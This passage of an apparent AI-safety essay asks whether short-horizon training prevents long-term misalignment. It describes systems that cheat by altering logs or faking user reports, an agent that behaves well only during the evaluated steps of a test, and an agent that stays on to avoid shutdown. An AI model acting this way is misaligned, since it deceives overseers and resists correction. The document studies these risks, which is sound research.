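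Barak and Edelman made their case in 2022, and AI agents have since completed much larger projects. Some of these still count as short-term by Barak and Edelman's definition. For example, software can check a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as soon as agents finish it, even if the work takes eleven days. METR's finding that models still do worse on tasks that require judgment also fits their argument, but it doesn't show that the difference will last.

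### How short-term cheating can lead to longer aims

Christiano agrees that AI systems will probably be best at short, well-defined tasks. But in *Mechanism 1*, a comment on Barak and Edelman's essay, he describes how a company could create long-term goals while trying to train for short ones:

1. A company trains an AI system to write code and rewards it according to how the code performs in its first hour of use.
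2. The system learns to hide problems, for example by altering logs or faking user reports.
3. Weeks later, the company discovers some of these tricks and trains the system not to use them.
4. The system may learn not to cheat, or it may learn not to cheat in ways that people will discover later.

In the second case, the system now takes account of what happens weeks after its task, although the company wanted only good code.

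The same thing could happen through selection alone. Suppose 95 of 100 candidate systems have short-term goals and cheat whenever it helps them within the hour, while 5 have long-term goals and avoid cheating that people would discover later. If each round of checks removes 90% of the first group and none of the second, the systems with long-term goals make up 34% of the survivors after one round and 84% after two.

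Christiano roughly estimates a 40% chance of a significant problem with this kind of tampering if developers keep using similar methods. One objection is that companies would notice, because covering up every trace is difficult and the company using the system would suffer from its cheating, much as it would from a dishonest employee's. Christiano replies that companies would probably notice, but might respond with the same quick retraining that causes the problem. If they had no easy technical solution, competition would push them to accept that risk.

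A company could instead judge the code by reading it and asking the system to explain its decisions. This avoids rewarding manipulated results, but the company would lose useful information, since running a program is one of the best ways to find out whether it works. MONA has a similar drawback.

### Can a short-sighted agent be deceptively aligned?

A deceptively aligned agent behaves well during training and testing so that it can pursue its own goals later. One online commenter claims that an agent can't do this if it can't plan more than a dozen steps ahead. The commenter recommends that developers do as much of the planning as possible through explicit tree search, where people can inspect the simulated states, rather than through learned value estimates.

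A short planning horizon can remove an agent's incentive to behave well early in a test in order to be released. Suppose a test lasts 50 steps, cheating earns 1 extra point per step, and an agent that passes is released and then earns 20 extra points per step. At step 1, an agent that plans 12 steps ahead (H = 12) does not count the points it would earn after release, so it cheats at once. If evaluators check every step, they catch it immediately.

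But if evaluators check only the last ten steps, the agent can pass. At step 41, its window reaches step 52 and includes two steps after release. Behaving well loses it 10 points and gains it 40, so it behaves well until the test ends. A cutoff therefore prevents patient deception only if evaluators check behaviour while release is still beyond the agent's horizon.

The claim also holds only if the whole agent is short-sighted, not just its search. Leaf values can include rewards from after release, and a network can look ahead without a search. An agent could also learn to recognise tests and behave well in them by habit, without planning.

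Christiano adds that training on short tasks may favour deceptive agents. An agent with almost any long-term goal has a reason to perform well in training, because doing so keeps training from changing its goal. Only a narrow range of short-term goals leads to equally good performance. Edelman finds this plausible but speculative, and doubts that anyone can yet predict which kind of goal training will produce.

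### Power-seeking without long plans

The usual theory of power-seeking concerns far-sighted agents. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* quotes a conjecture by Turner and colleagues that, with a discount factor close to 1, the best policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. The paper objects that Turner and colleagues offer no extended argument for the step from avoiding shutdown to accumulating resources. The conjecture also doesn't cover short-sighted agents.

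An agent might resist shutdown even without a long plan. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that people want to shut down, but whose reward function rewards steps towards shutdown as if they were the goal itself. The agent may then stay on to keep collecting those rewards.

For instance, suppose an agent earns 1 point for each step towards its off switch, including pressing it, and nothing for stepping away. It is one step from the switch and plans five steps ahead. Pressing the switch at once earns 1 point. Stepping away, back, away and back again before pressing earns 3. The agent therefore steps away, and because it replans at every step, it never presses the switch. With H = 1 it would press at once, so the danger here disappears with a horizon of one step but not five.

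Few experiments have varied the horizon and directly measured power-seeking or tampering. The closest is MONA's camera task, where longer training windows led to more cheating, but the task takes place on a tiny grid.

Another experiment suggests that changing the training horizon doesn't always change behaviour. In *Completion vs Optimality* (2026), agents control a simulated bricklayer who chooses how hard to work each year while damage accumulates. The researchers trained ten agents at each of four horizons, from 13 to 49 years, and tested all of them over 49 years. At each horizon, six to eight of the ten agents settled on nearly the same pattern of effort, whether they had trained on 13 years or 49, and scored about 0.523, far from the best possible plan's 0.271. The task didn't involve power or tampering.
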